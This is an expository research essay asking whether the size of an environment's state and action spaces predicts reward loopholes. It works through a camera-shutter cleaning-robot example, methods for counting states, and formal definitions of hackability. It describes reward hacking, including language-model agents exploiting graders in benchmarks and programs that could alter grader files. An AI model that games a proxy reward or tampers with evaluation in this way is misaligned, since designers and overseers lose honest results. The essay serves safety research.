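# State-space and action-space size as predictors of reward loopholes

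## What reward loopholes are and why environment size was expected to predict them

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The reward is a stand-in for some result that the designer wants. A reward loophole is a defect in the reward or the environment that lets an agent earn high reward without achieving that result. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers gave an agent points for hitting green blocks along the track, and the agent learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes this case and mentions a collection of around 60 like it. New cases continue to appear. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour,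 many of them involving loopholes.

People who build, buy or audit training environments want to know in advance which ones are likely to contain loopholes. Size is an obvious thing to measure, meaning the number of situations an environment can be in and the number of moves it allows. There are serious arguments that larger environments should contain more loopholes, and they are easiest to judge with an example small enough that its situations and moves can be counted by hand.

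### A cleaning robot with six states

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. In one of the paper's cases, the robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, so it might simply close its eyes. A simplified version of that robot, with invented numbers, shows all the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting step by step.

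The floor has a large mess, a small mess or no mess, and the shutter on the robot's camera is open or shut. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 states. The set of states is the state space S, and |S| is its size. The robot has three actions: clean, press the shutter button, or wait. They form the action space A, so |A| = 3. The transitions are the rules that lead from one state to the next. Cleaning with the shutter open turns a large mess into a small one, or a small one into none. Cleaning with the shutter shut does nothing, because the robot cannot find the mess. The button flips the shutter, and waiting changes nothing. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. (Transitions may also involve chance; these do not.)

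The designer wants a clean floor but can check it only through the camera, so the robot earns 1 point for every step that ends with the camera detecting no mess. This is the proxy reward, which the agent trains on. The true reward, which measures what the designer wanted, would be 1 point for every step that ends with a clean floor. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, and the return is the total reward over a run. Every run starts with a large mess and an open shutter and lasts ten steps.

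With three choices in each of six states there are 3⁶ = 729 deterministic policies (policies that never randomise), few enough to sort completely:

| What the robot does | Number of policies | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts the shutter at once and leaves it shut | 162 | 10 | 0 |
| Cleans until the mess is gone | 81 | 9 | 9 |
| Cleans once, then shuts the shutter for good | 54 | 9 | 0 |
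| Keeps opening and shutting the shutter beside a mess | 108 | 5 | 0 |
| Leaves the mess in plain view | 324 | 0 | 0 |

Actually cleaning the floor loses a point because a small mess is still visible after the first step. An agent that maximises proxy return will therefore shut its camera and leave the floor dirty.

The one defect in this environment is that a blind camera scores the same as a clean floor. That defect is the loophole, and an exploit is a behaviour that uses it. The robot can wait in the dark, scrub uselessly in the dark, do half the job first, or flicker the shutter. In total, 162 + 54 + 108 = 324 policies use the loophole, and a single repair (no points while the shutter is shut) reduces their proxy return to zero. The number of exploits can thus be hundreds of times the number of loopholes, even in an environment with six states.

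The literature mostly names the behaviour, as in "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", rather than the loophole that allows it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) comes close to separating the two when it defines reward hacking as getting more reward than intended by "exploiting loopholes in the process determining the reward". It traces those loopholes to either a reward function that rewards the wrong thing or an agent that interferes with how the reward is computed. Dharna and colleagues instead distinguish flawed training signals from environments that fail to enforce the limits their developers intended. The shutter example could fit either category, since the designer could fix the reward or could weld the shutter open and remove the button. The second repair removes the loophole by reducing the number of actions from three to two, which slightly supports size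 as a predictor.

### The argument from a larger search space

The first reason to expect size to predict loopholes is that larger environments allow more policies. An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has up to |A|^|S| deterministic policies, a number that grows exponentially with the number of states. Doubling the robot's actions from three to six would raise the total from 729 to 46,656. Doubling its states from six to twelve instead would raise it to 531,441, the square of the original figure. Adding a second room with its own mess, and a fourth action for moving between the rooms, would give 36 states and 4³⁶ policies, about 5 × 10²¹. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 150 million years. The agent might end up following any of these policies, and the designer had only a few of them in mind.

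*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the best-known version of the prediction, that reward hacking will become more common "as agents and environments increase in complexity". The paper compares hacks to software bugs, which are much more likely in complex programs, and argues that the probability of a viable hack likewise increases greatly with the complexity of the agent and its available strategies. For example, an agent could in principle execute arbitrary code from inside Super Mario just by playing. Consistent with this prediction, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a formal study, lists limiting the set of possible policies as one way to prevent hacking in practice.

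Having more possible policies matters because designers cannot keep up with them all. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward, and they note that a specification rests on assumptions that often "simply never occurred to the designer". Researchers become more likely to build in false assumptions as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail, but this can happen easily even in a simple stacking task. Researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. A full specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block.

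*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the claim that checking falls behind. In its model, an agent has T tools, and separate aspects of the agent's work can go well or badly. Each tool adds at least one aspect (whether it was used properly), and a fixed share of the pairs of tools add another (whether the output of one suited the other). The total therefore grows at least as fast as the square of T. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of aspects evaluated falls towards zero. For example, if every pair interacts and the designer can make five checks per tool, ten tools have 55 aspects, of which the designer can check 50. A hundred tools have 5,050, of which the designer can check 500, about a tenth.

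The proof is sound given its assumptions, but its conclusion depends heavily on them. Wang and Huang take it as an axiom that interacting pairs of tools raise questions that checking each tool alone does not settle, and they assume that every aspect of quality requires a minimum amount of resources. If tools combine according to one uniform rule, a designer might cover many pairs by checking that rule once. The result also counts tools, which are similar to actions, and aspects of quality, but it does not address the number of states.

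For state-space size, the closest result is a theorem in Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. Nayebi models a human and an AI system that exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of how good a task's outcome is lie within a small margin of each other. For one task with D possible states, the number of messages needed grows at most in proportion to D, plus a term that depends on the margin and the permitted chance of failure. D itself grows exponentially with the number of features in the environment, so twenty yes-or-no features already make 1,048,576 states. This supports the view that agreement is harder to reach in larger state spaces. However, Nayebi also cites an earlier result in which the bound does not depend on the number of states, provided that the two parties start from the same prior beliefs. The effect of a large state space therefore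 depends on how much the human and the AI already share about it. Neither result measures the number of loopholes.

The last part of the argument is that a stronger optimiser searches more policies, so it is more likely to find a harmful one that the designer did not check. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer intended. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines optimisation power as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to", which depends on model size, training steps, action space and observation space. A larger action space therefore gives the designer more to check and, on this definition, also makes the agent a stronger searcher.

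Put together, the argument is a good one, and people still make it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, holds that hacking by today's large models is more than a collection of local bugs, because these models operate in "high-dimensional, open-ended spaces" and can reason about how they are being evaluated. (The second of those reasons has nothing to do with size.)

But none of these papers claims that |S| or |A| predicts the number of loopholes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses complexity, and lists "complicated systems" as one of six sources of reward hacking. Another is Goodhart's law (a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimises it), which can operate in an environment of any size. The paper's comparison with software also fits a state count poorly, because bugs are likely in complicated programs, and even a simple program can have many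 states. A single line of code that increments a 64-bit counter has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Inferring more loopholes from more policies requires a further premise, central to the dispute about size, that the unchecked policies contain new defects at a roughly steady rate as the environment grows. If growth only multiplies the ways of using an old defect, the number of exploits increases but the number of loopholes does not.

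### Loopholes present, loopholes found, harm done

Whether size predicts reward hacking is three questions: how many loopholes an environment contains, how likely a given agent is to find one, and how much damage follows when it does. Size may bear on each differently. The six-state robot example has one loophole. A policy drawn at random has a 162 in 729 chance, or two in nine, of being a best-scoring exploit, which is twice its chance of cleaning the floor. The exploit earns nine points less true return than doing the task as intended.

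If the shutter instead closed only after a code of five correct presses in a row on a three-button panel, the environment would have more states, because it would have to track the presses. It would still have only one loophole. But the extra size would make discovery less likely, because an agent pressing at random would get the code right once in 243 attempts on average, and a weak agent might never find it.

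A larger environment can also make agents more likely to discover a loophole without changing the loophole itself. If the mess has 21 levels, from spotless to dreadful, instead of three, the robot has 42 states. An honest robot that starts at the worst level needs 20 steps to finish, so it earns no reward in a ten-step run. Shutting the camera still takes one press and earns 10 points. Someone who watched agents train in both versions would see more cheating in the larger one and might conclude that it had more loopholes.

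Two benchmarks for language-model agents suggest that this confusion is a practical danger. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes hard variants of its tasks, which have more steps, larger data and tighter budgets but the same openings for cheating. Exploit rates rose on the hard variants for all models, including those that never cheated on the standard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three puzzles, each with the same two kinds of hack available at five levels of difficulty. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose with difficulty.

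The second benchmark made three puzzles harder in ways that affected the size of the state space differently. Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi enlarges the state space, since n disks have 3ⁿ legal arrangements. Shuffling the 15-Puzzle more thoroughly at the start leaves the set of possible board positions unchanged. Allowing fewer guesses in Wordle shortens the game and so reduces the number of situations that can arise. With only ten games for each combination of model, puzzle and difficulty level, the figures are rough, but they suggest that the effort of honest play is a likelier driver of the hack rate than size.

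Environment size even more clearly fails to determine how much harm an exploit does, because harm depends on what the states stand for in the world, and a count of states doesn't include that information. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that can either press or not press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. They use the example to criticize a particular measure of an agent's influence, which would be only one bit in this case. The example works equally well against a count of actions, since the agent has only two and one of them is a disaster.

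Size is an appealing predictor because it is much easier to measure than loopholes are to count. The number of actions is often written in the environment's interface, and the way the program encodes states gives an upper limit on their number. Both figures are available before anyone trains an agent, and both allow hundreds of environments to be compared on one scale. To count loopholes, someone has to find them, by training agents and watching them or by reading the code, and then judge what the designer intended. Amodei and colleagues warn that hacks often go undetected inside larger systems. Dharna and colleagues add that surprising behaviour across machine learning is seldom formally documented and circulates mostly as anecdote. Anecdotes are a poor substitute for a count because they leave out environments, including large ones, where nobody found a loophole.

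## How to count states and actions

A state count can mean three things, and the three numbers can differ by tens of thousands of orders of magnitude for the same game. Nominal size is the number of states the encoding can express, including those that never occur. Reachable size is the number of states an agent can reach from the start. Effective size is the number left after merging states that have the same future transitions, proxy rewards and true rewards. Action spaces also have a nominal and an effective size, since several buttons may do the same thing.

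### The robot counted three ways

Nominal size is the number of combinations of values that the stored variables can hold. Suppose the cleaning robot's program stores the mess level in one byte and the shutter position in another. Each byte can hold 256 values, so the nominal size is 256 × 256 = 65,536 states, of which the program uses very few.

Counting the reachable states requires a search. The search begins with the starting state on a list, tries every action from it, and adds any resulting state that is not yet listed. It then does the same from each new state until no more appear. If transitions involve chance, it adds every outcome with a non-zero probability. The robot starts with a large mess and an open shutter, and after three rounds the list holds all six states and stops growing.

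Effective size needs an exact rule for merging. The usual one is bisimulation. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states s and s′ belong in the same group if, for every action a and every group C,

r(s, a) = r(s′, a) and Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a), summing over all states u in C.

Here r is the immediate reward and P(u | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to u. Every action must give the same reward from either state and have the same probability of leading to each group.

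*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gave an algorithm that finds the coarsest grouping that satisfies the definition, even though the definition looks circular because it uses the groups to define the groups. As *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes it, the algorithm starts with all states in one group and keeps splitting groups whose members differ in their rewards or in their probabilities of moving to some group.

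The first round splits the robot's states by reward. Once the floor is clean, every action earns a proxy point and a true point whether the shutter is open or shut, so those two states stay together. The two states with a mess behind a shut shutter also stay together for now, since in both of them cleaning or waiting earns only a proxy point and pressing the button earns nothing. The visible large mess and the visible small mess separate, because cleaning up the small one earns both points. This leaves four groups. The second round splits states by the groups their actions lead to. Opening the shutter reveals a large mess in one hidden state and a small mess in the other, and those are now in different groups, so the hidden states separate too. A third round splits nothing, so the effective size is five.

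Textbook bisimulation uses a single reward, but a count meant for studying loopholes has to use both the proxy reward and the true reward. Suppose the shutter jams the first time it closes. A dirty floor behind the jammed shutter and a clean floor both guarantee a point of proxy reward per step forever, so they count as the same state if only the proxy reward is used. Merging them would remove the loophole from the model, and including the true reward prevents this by keeping them separate.

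Bisimulation also compares actions by their labels, so it cannot merge mirror-image states. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) gives the example of CartPole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Pushing left under a pole leaning left mirrors pushing right under a pole leaning right, but the two actions have different labels. An MDP (Markov decision process) homomorphism can merge them. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two kinds of map it uses. A state map sends each state to a state of a smaller model, and an action map, which can differ between states, sends each available action to an action of that model. Any two state-action pairs mapped to the same pair must earn the same reward and have the same chance of moving into each group of merged states.

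Homomorphisms also merge duplicate actions. When the shutter is shut on a mess, cleaning and waiting have the same effect, and once the floor is clean, all three actions have the same effect. The robot's 6 × 3 = 18 combinations of state and action therefore reduce to 11, and its 729 policies to 3 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 36. There is still one loophole after merging, but the number of policies that use it falls from 324 to 16.

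### One Atari game

Most research on Atari games runs them through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an interface to an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), the screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 colours, and the console has 128 bytes of memory.

A game screen with 33,600 pixels and 128 possible colours per pixel has 128^33,600 possible images, or about 10^70,802. The same game's memory holds 1,024 bits, so it can take 2¹⁰²⁴ values, or about 10³⁰⁸. The screen count is larger because it includes every image the screen could show, and almost all of those are coloured static that no game ever draws.

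Neither figure is exactly a count of states. The memory count is too low to be an upper limit because it omits the console's registers and counters, which ALE stores when it saves a game. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, put the emulator's full state at 10 to 12 kilobytes, and ten kilobytes can take more than 10^24,000 values. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, calls it naive to treat screens as states, since a screen is only an observation from which the agent must infer the state. A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. The usual remedy is to give the agent the last four frames, which raises the nominal count to the fourth power.

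The game comes in other encodings too. The documentation by the Farama Foundation, which maintains ALE, offers the screen in full colour (three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel), in greyscale, or not at all, with the 128 bytes of memory in its place. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) reduces the palette from 128 colours to 8, "without much loss of information". A few multiplications give the nominal size of each version:

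| Encoding of one moment of Pong | Nominal number of states |
|---|---|
| 128 bytes of memory | 10^308 |
| Screen in 8 colours | 10^30,344 |
| Screen in 128 colours | 10^70,802 |
| Screen in 256 shades of grey | 10^80,917 |
| Screen in full colour | 10^242,751 |
| Four consecutive screens in 128 colours | 10^283,209 |

Reachable counts are much rarer, and Laidlaw's team produced the best set. Before their work, the number of states was unknown even for many popular environments. They built a dataset called BRIDGE, with complete tables of states, transitions and rewards for 155 environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from Procgen, a suite of generated video games, and 33 on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Their program ran the same search as for the robot. It restored the emulator to a saved state, took an untried action, recorded the reward and the next state, and repeated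 this until it had tried every action in every state it found.

The grid worlds are small enough to check by hand. An empty 5 × 5 MiniGrid room, walls included, has nine floor squares, and the agent can face four ways, which gives 36 states. Laidlaw and colleagues list 37, and the extra state is presumably the finished game. The same calculation, including the extra state, gives their figure of 785 for a 16 × 16 room.

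For Atari they limited the number of decisions in a run, and each decision held one joystick position for 30 frames, or half a second. The counts for three of the games were:

| Decisions in a run | Pong | Breakout | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 255 | 1,270 | 3,160 |
| 40 | 16,000 | 6,120 | 20,800 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16,200 | 34,000 |
| 70 | 2,890,000 | 78,300 | 70,200 |

Pong has six useful actions, so a run of 20 decisions can follow 6²⁰ different sequences, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Together, these sequences lead to only 255 states. At 100 decisions, or 50 seconds of play, the number of states reaches 34.6 million. The number also varies greatly between games with the same nominal size. With ten decisions, the shooting game Atlantis has 49 states, while the racing game Enduro, which runs on the same console, has 25.4 million, about half a million times as many.

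To get these counts, the researchers removed all randomness, ended each game at the first lost life and left out any version with more than 100 million states. They call a full table for a game of normal length intractable, so nobody knows the reachable size of a complete game of Pong. They also merged states that showed the same screen, earned the same rewards and led to the same next states, because the emulator stores superfluous data. Their figures therefore fall between reachable and effective size.

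Even careful counts like these predicted little about how hard a game was to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on every environment and compared the amount of training each needed with several theoretical estimates. One estimate was simply the number of states times the number of actions times the length of a run. Among the environments that the algorithms solved, its rank correlation with the training needed was 0.26 for PPO and 0.31 for DQN, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their own measure, roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search before random play reveals the best next move, reached 0.81 and 0.74. Learning difficulty is a different matter from loopholes, but theorists did have a proof connecting it to size, and nobody has one for loopholes. (The proof assumes an agent that explores systematically, and PPO and DQN explore at random,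 which helps explain the weak result.)

The number of actions also depends on the encoding. The joystick has nine positions and one button, so the nominal action space has 18 actions. ALE can reduce it to the moves that matter in a given game, and Castro notes that Phoenix goes from 18 to 8. The number of distinct effects also changes from moment to moment. Bellemare and colleagues observe that pulling down does nothing in Beam Rider, and neither does pressing the button after a bullet has been fired. Their planning program tried every action, compared the resulting emulator states, and kept one action from each group that produced the same state. This is a practical way to measure an effective action space.

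### Robots with continuous controls

A robot's motor can usually apply any force between two limits, so the robot's action space is infinite. A state space of joint angles and speeds is also infinite. Counting states or actions is therefore useless for comparing such environments. One substitute is dimension, the number of independent quantities needed to specify an action or a state. For example, a robot with six motors has a six-dimensional action space.

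Another way is to count at a chosen resolution. If each of d joints is rounded to one of k levels, there are kᵈ actions. With 21 levels, six joints give 21⁶ = 85,766,121 actions, and seventeen joints give about 3 × 10²². With only three levels (full reverse, off and full forward), the counts fall to 729 and about 129 million. The logarithm of the count is d times the logarithm of k, so the count ranks environments in the same order as dimension does if they all use the same resolution. A report that gives d and k separately is easier to interpret than one that gives only the total count.

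Rounding can also remove exploits, such as one that needs a force between two grid points. The count then describes a slightly different environment from the one the agent will act in. Counting at the computer's own resolution avoids this but produces a figure with no practical meaning. Six 32-bit numbers have 2¹⁹² combinations, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, and most of them differ by amounts too small to affect the robot.

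Atari games allow a clean comparison of finite and infinite action spaces. *CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) replaces ALE's 18 actions with three continuous numbers: how far to push the joystick, in which direction, and how hard to press the button. The software converts these numbers back into the original 18 joystick events, so the underlying game is unchanged. Breakout can therefore have four, eighteen or infinitely many actions, depending on which interface the researcher selects. The conversion depends on a threshold for how far the stick must move before it registers. At a threshold of 0.9, the diagonal positions are impossible to trigger, so the infinite action space can produce only ten of the eighteen events and is effectively smaller than the finite 18-action space.

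Merging also works in continuous spaces. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) extends the definition of MDP homomorphisms to them. The merged space may still be infinite, though, in which case one still has to report its dimension.

### Language models and their replies

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible replies.

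The sizes of the state and action spaces depend on what counts as an action. For example, a language model that writes 1,000-token replies from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible replies to a question. If a whole reply counts as one action, the question has one state and 10^5,000 actions. If each token counts as an action, there are only 100,000 actions, but the state must include the text so far, and there are about 10^4,995 possible unfinished replies. The choice moves a number with thousands of digits from |A| to |S|, even though the model and the question are the same.

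Replies can have very few distinct effects. Suppose a question is multiple choice with four options, and the grader (the program or test that computes the score) reads only the letter on the last line. Every reply has one of five effects: A, B, C, D or no valid answer. If the reply is instead a program that the grader runs, replies that differ only in their comments still have the same effect, but there are far more than five possible effects, and some may alter the grader's own files. The count should therefore cover everything on the machine that the program can change, including things the designer never thought of as part of the task.

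Text-adventure games fall in between. In Zork, the player types commands of up to five words from a vocabulary of 697. *How To Avoid Being Eaten By a Grue* (2020) calculates 697⁵ possible commands, about 1.64 × 10¹⁴. Counting only the commands made by filling in the game's 237 sentence templates, such as a verb followed by an object, reduces this to about 1.15 × 10⁸, but most of those still do nothing. *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019) presents Jericho, a toolkit that can execute a command and check whether it changed the game's world. The paper calls commands that do so "valid actions". The number of valid actions is close to an effective count, except that two valid commands can make the same change.

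### Why nominal size cannot determine the number of loopholes

Suppose someone fits the cleaning robot with 100 lamps that flicker at random and affect nothing else. Each of its six states now comes in 2¹⁰⁰ versions, one for each pattern of lamps, so there are about 7.6 × 10³⁰ states. There is still only one loophole, since the robot can earn points by shutting its camera, and withholding points while the shutter is shut still fixes it.

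The lamps flicker, so all these states occur, and reachable size grows as much as nominal size. Only effective size stays the same. Bisimulation puts all the lamp patterns for a given mess and shutter position back into one group, because the pattern affects neither reward nor the chance of moving to another group. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives a household example, in which the merged states include where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, but leave out the wallpaper.

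This kind of merging also preserves the rewards that policies can earn. *Geometric Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates a theorem by Ravindran and Barto (2001) that an optimal policy for the merged model converts into an optimal policy for the original. The same conversion works for exploits if the merging preserves both the proxy and true rewards. A policy that earns ten proxy points and no true points in the merged model earns the same in the original, regardless of which lamps are on.

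No formula can give the number of loopholes from the nominal |S| and |A| alone. The original and repaired robots both have six states and three actions, but the original has one loophole and the repaired one has none. The lamps show the converse, that the number of loopholes can stay fixed while |S| grows without limit.

Standard options in widely used software can inflate the state count much as adding useless lamps to a robot would. In Pong, switching from 128 colours to full colour leaves the pictures the same but multiplies the nominal number of states by about 10^171,948, without changing which loopholes the game has.

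Nominal size could still correlate with reward loopholes, even though the argument rules out a formula relating them. If one team encodes all its environments in the same way, those with more states may also have more objects and more rules, and each rule is another chance to make a mistake. Nominal size could then be a useful rough guide within that collection. The correlation would break if someone changed the image format in half of the environments, and it can't be assumed to hold for environments built elsewhere.

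Re-encoding can still change which loopholes an agent finds. When Farebrother and Castro trained a SAC agent on the continuous version of the Atari games, it scored far below DQN on the original version. They think the most likely reason is that DQN had been tuned for the original, but the encoding mattered too. For example, SAC's initial settings biased it towards moving right. Castro also reports that DQN's scores change considerably with the number of frames it receives or the number of redundant actions it has. An auditor who re-encodes an environment and then sees less cheating may have made the loophole harder to find without removing it.

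Effective size is the only one of the three that useless detail cannot inflate, so it is the fairest candidate for predicting loopholes. It does not determine their number either. Under bisimulation, repairing the robot raises its effective size from five to six, because a shut camera now earns less than an open one when the floor is clean, and the two states can no longer be merged. An MDP homomorphism can still merge them by relabelling the actions, so it gives five both before and after the repair. Removing a loophole can therefore leave the effective size unchanged or even increase it.

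Counting states after merging equivalent ones is difficult. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) warns that slight numerical differences in rewards or probabilities can produce vastly different groupings, so a reward of 1.0001 in place of 1 may split what everyone would regard as one state. Allowing a small tolerance makes the computation hard. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) proved that finding the smallest approximately equivalent model is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. A looser rule merges states that have the same value to the agent, and *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives an example where this reduces four states to two, although bisimulation would keep them apart. Merging by proxy value is a poor choice for studying loopholes because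 a robot that has blinded its camera and one that has cleaned the floor can both expect a point per step from then on, so the rule could treat them as the same state.

The largest practical obstacle to counting effective size is that it depends on the true reward, which in most environments nobody has written down for every state. Someone who could write it down would already know where it disagrees with the proxy reward, and so would have done much of the work of finding the loopholes.

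## How to count reward loopholes

The true reward is difficult to write down, so research on reward hacking usually takes it as given. This assumption is unrealistic outside small examples, but it allows the exact definition we need to count loopholes.

### When two rewards disagree

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards by how they rank policies. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

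J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, and unhackable otherwise. The six-state cleaning robot's rewards are hackable because switching from cleaning the floor to shutting the camera raises the proxy return from 9 to 10 and lowers the true return from 9 to 0.

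A pair of rewards is unhackable if the two rank all policies identically (making them equivalent) or if one gives every policy the same return (making it trivial). The main theorem is that no other pairs are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which every state is reachable. It places no other condition on the transitions or on the number of states or actions.

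It takes little to make a pair of rewards hackable, as the repaired robot shows. This robot earns no proxy points while its shutter is shut. One policy cleans the floor in two steps and then shuts the camera permanently, earning 9 true points but only 1 proxy point. Another policy keeps the camera open, but whenever it sees a mess, it cleans with probability one half and otherwise waits. It earns about 7 points on average under both rewards. The second policy has the higher proxy return and the lower true return, so the pair is hackable. Nobody would call this a loophole, because an agent that maximises proxy return in the repaired environment cleans the floor promptly and leaves the camera open.

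The theorem holds because return is linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the number of times it can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if the environment discounts the future. Its return is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), summing over all states and actions.

A policy's return adds up the reward for each state-action pair, multiplied by how often the policy visits that pair. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with the same proxy return lie on a flat surface, as do policies with the same true return. If the two surfaces through a policy differ, they cross there and divide the surrounding space into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. A stochastic policy can shift its probabilities slightly in any direction, so some nearby policy lies in that wedge.

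This is avoidable only if the two surfaces coincide and both returns rise on the same side. Because the surfaces are flat, if they coincide around one policy, they agree everywhere, and the rewards are equivalent. The robot has 12 independent probabilities to adjust, two for each state, and a larger environment has more. But a single wedge is enough, so the extra probabilities don't change the answer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later derived the same theorem from a more general one about how returns change with a policy's action probabilities.

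Excluding implausible policies does not help much. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for only the policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only those that are almost deterministic. Both sets still allow small changes to a policy in every direction.

A finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, has gaps between its points, and the wedge may fall in a gap. For any reward and almost any finite set, there is a second reward that is unhackable with the first but neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the first reward into its negative. This eventually reverses every ranking, so at some point two policies must tie for the first time, and the reward at that point is the second reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the original theorem omitted the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one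 line. If they do, all the policies tie at once, and the resulting reward is trivial.

The repaired robot's true and proxy rewards are one such unhackable pair. Of its 729 deterministic policies, 81 clean the floor. These all earn 9 true points, and 9, 5 or 1 proxy points depending on what they do with the shutter afterwards. The other 648 earn nothing under either reward. No switch between deterministic policies raises one return and lowers the other, so the pair is unhackable on deterministic policies, although it is hackable on stochastic ones.

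The finite theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that the designer's proxy is one. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, which gives it eight possible policies. Cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. A proxy that assigns 1 to each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, even though there are still eight policies. It ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is now worth more than the other two together.

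Learning agents commonly choose actions with some randomness, so the theorem about stochastic policies is usually the relevant one. It implies that a yes-or-no test for hackability will return "yes" for almost every environment with an imperfect proxy, including the robot both before and after its repair. Because the result hardly varies between environments, it cannot correlate with |S| or |A|. A useful count has to leave out harmless disagreements.

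### A threshold of harm

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, mainly because it is symmetric. It also counts behaviours with a high true return and a low proxy return, which an agent training on the proxy is unlikely to discover; their example is a dishwashing agent that happens to solve climate change. They suggest counting two policies as evidence of hacking only if their true returns differ by more than a threshold ε, or weighting each disagreement by the chance that training will encounter it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a threshold for a related problem, in which the agent plans with a faulty model of the transitions. Its threshold requires both of the opposing differences in return to exceed ε.

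The repaired robot still counts as hackable under a threshold of this kind. If the dawdler is slow enough to earn 5 points under both rewards, it scores 4 more proxy points and 4 fewer true points than the robot that cleans and then shuts its camera, so the pair of rewards would remain hackable at any ε below 4. The comparison has to focus on policies that an agent would adopt by pursuing the proxy.

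*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an existing way of doing the task, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes rewards that were never sensible stand-ins, such as the negative of the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximizes proxy return has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

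It gives sensible answers for the cleaning robot. The base policy here is the dawdler, which earns about 7 points. Its camera is always open, so its proxy and true rewards are identical and their correlation is 1. In the original environment, the best proxy policy shuts the camera and earns no true points, which is less than the base policy earns, so the proxy is hackable. In the repaired environment, the best proxy policy earns 9 true points, so the proxy is not hackable.

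Laidlaw and colleagues also tried the definition on five environments. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on total commuting time. The trained agent blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. Its true return was about −57,400, compared with about −2,300 for the base policy. Training on the proxy also pushed the true return below the base policy's in simulations of a pandemic and of diabetes care, in a language model trained on a learned reward, and in a gridworld. The gridworld is tiny and the other four environments have large or infinite state spaces, but these results aren't evidence about whether size predicts loopholes, because the researchers were looking for examples of reward hacking.

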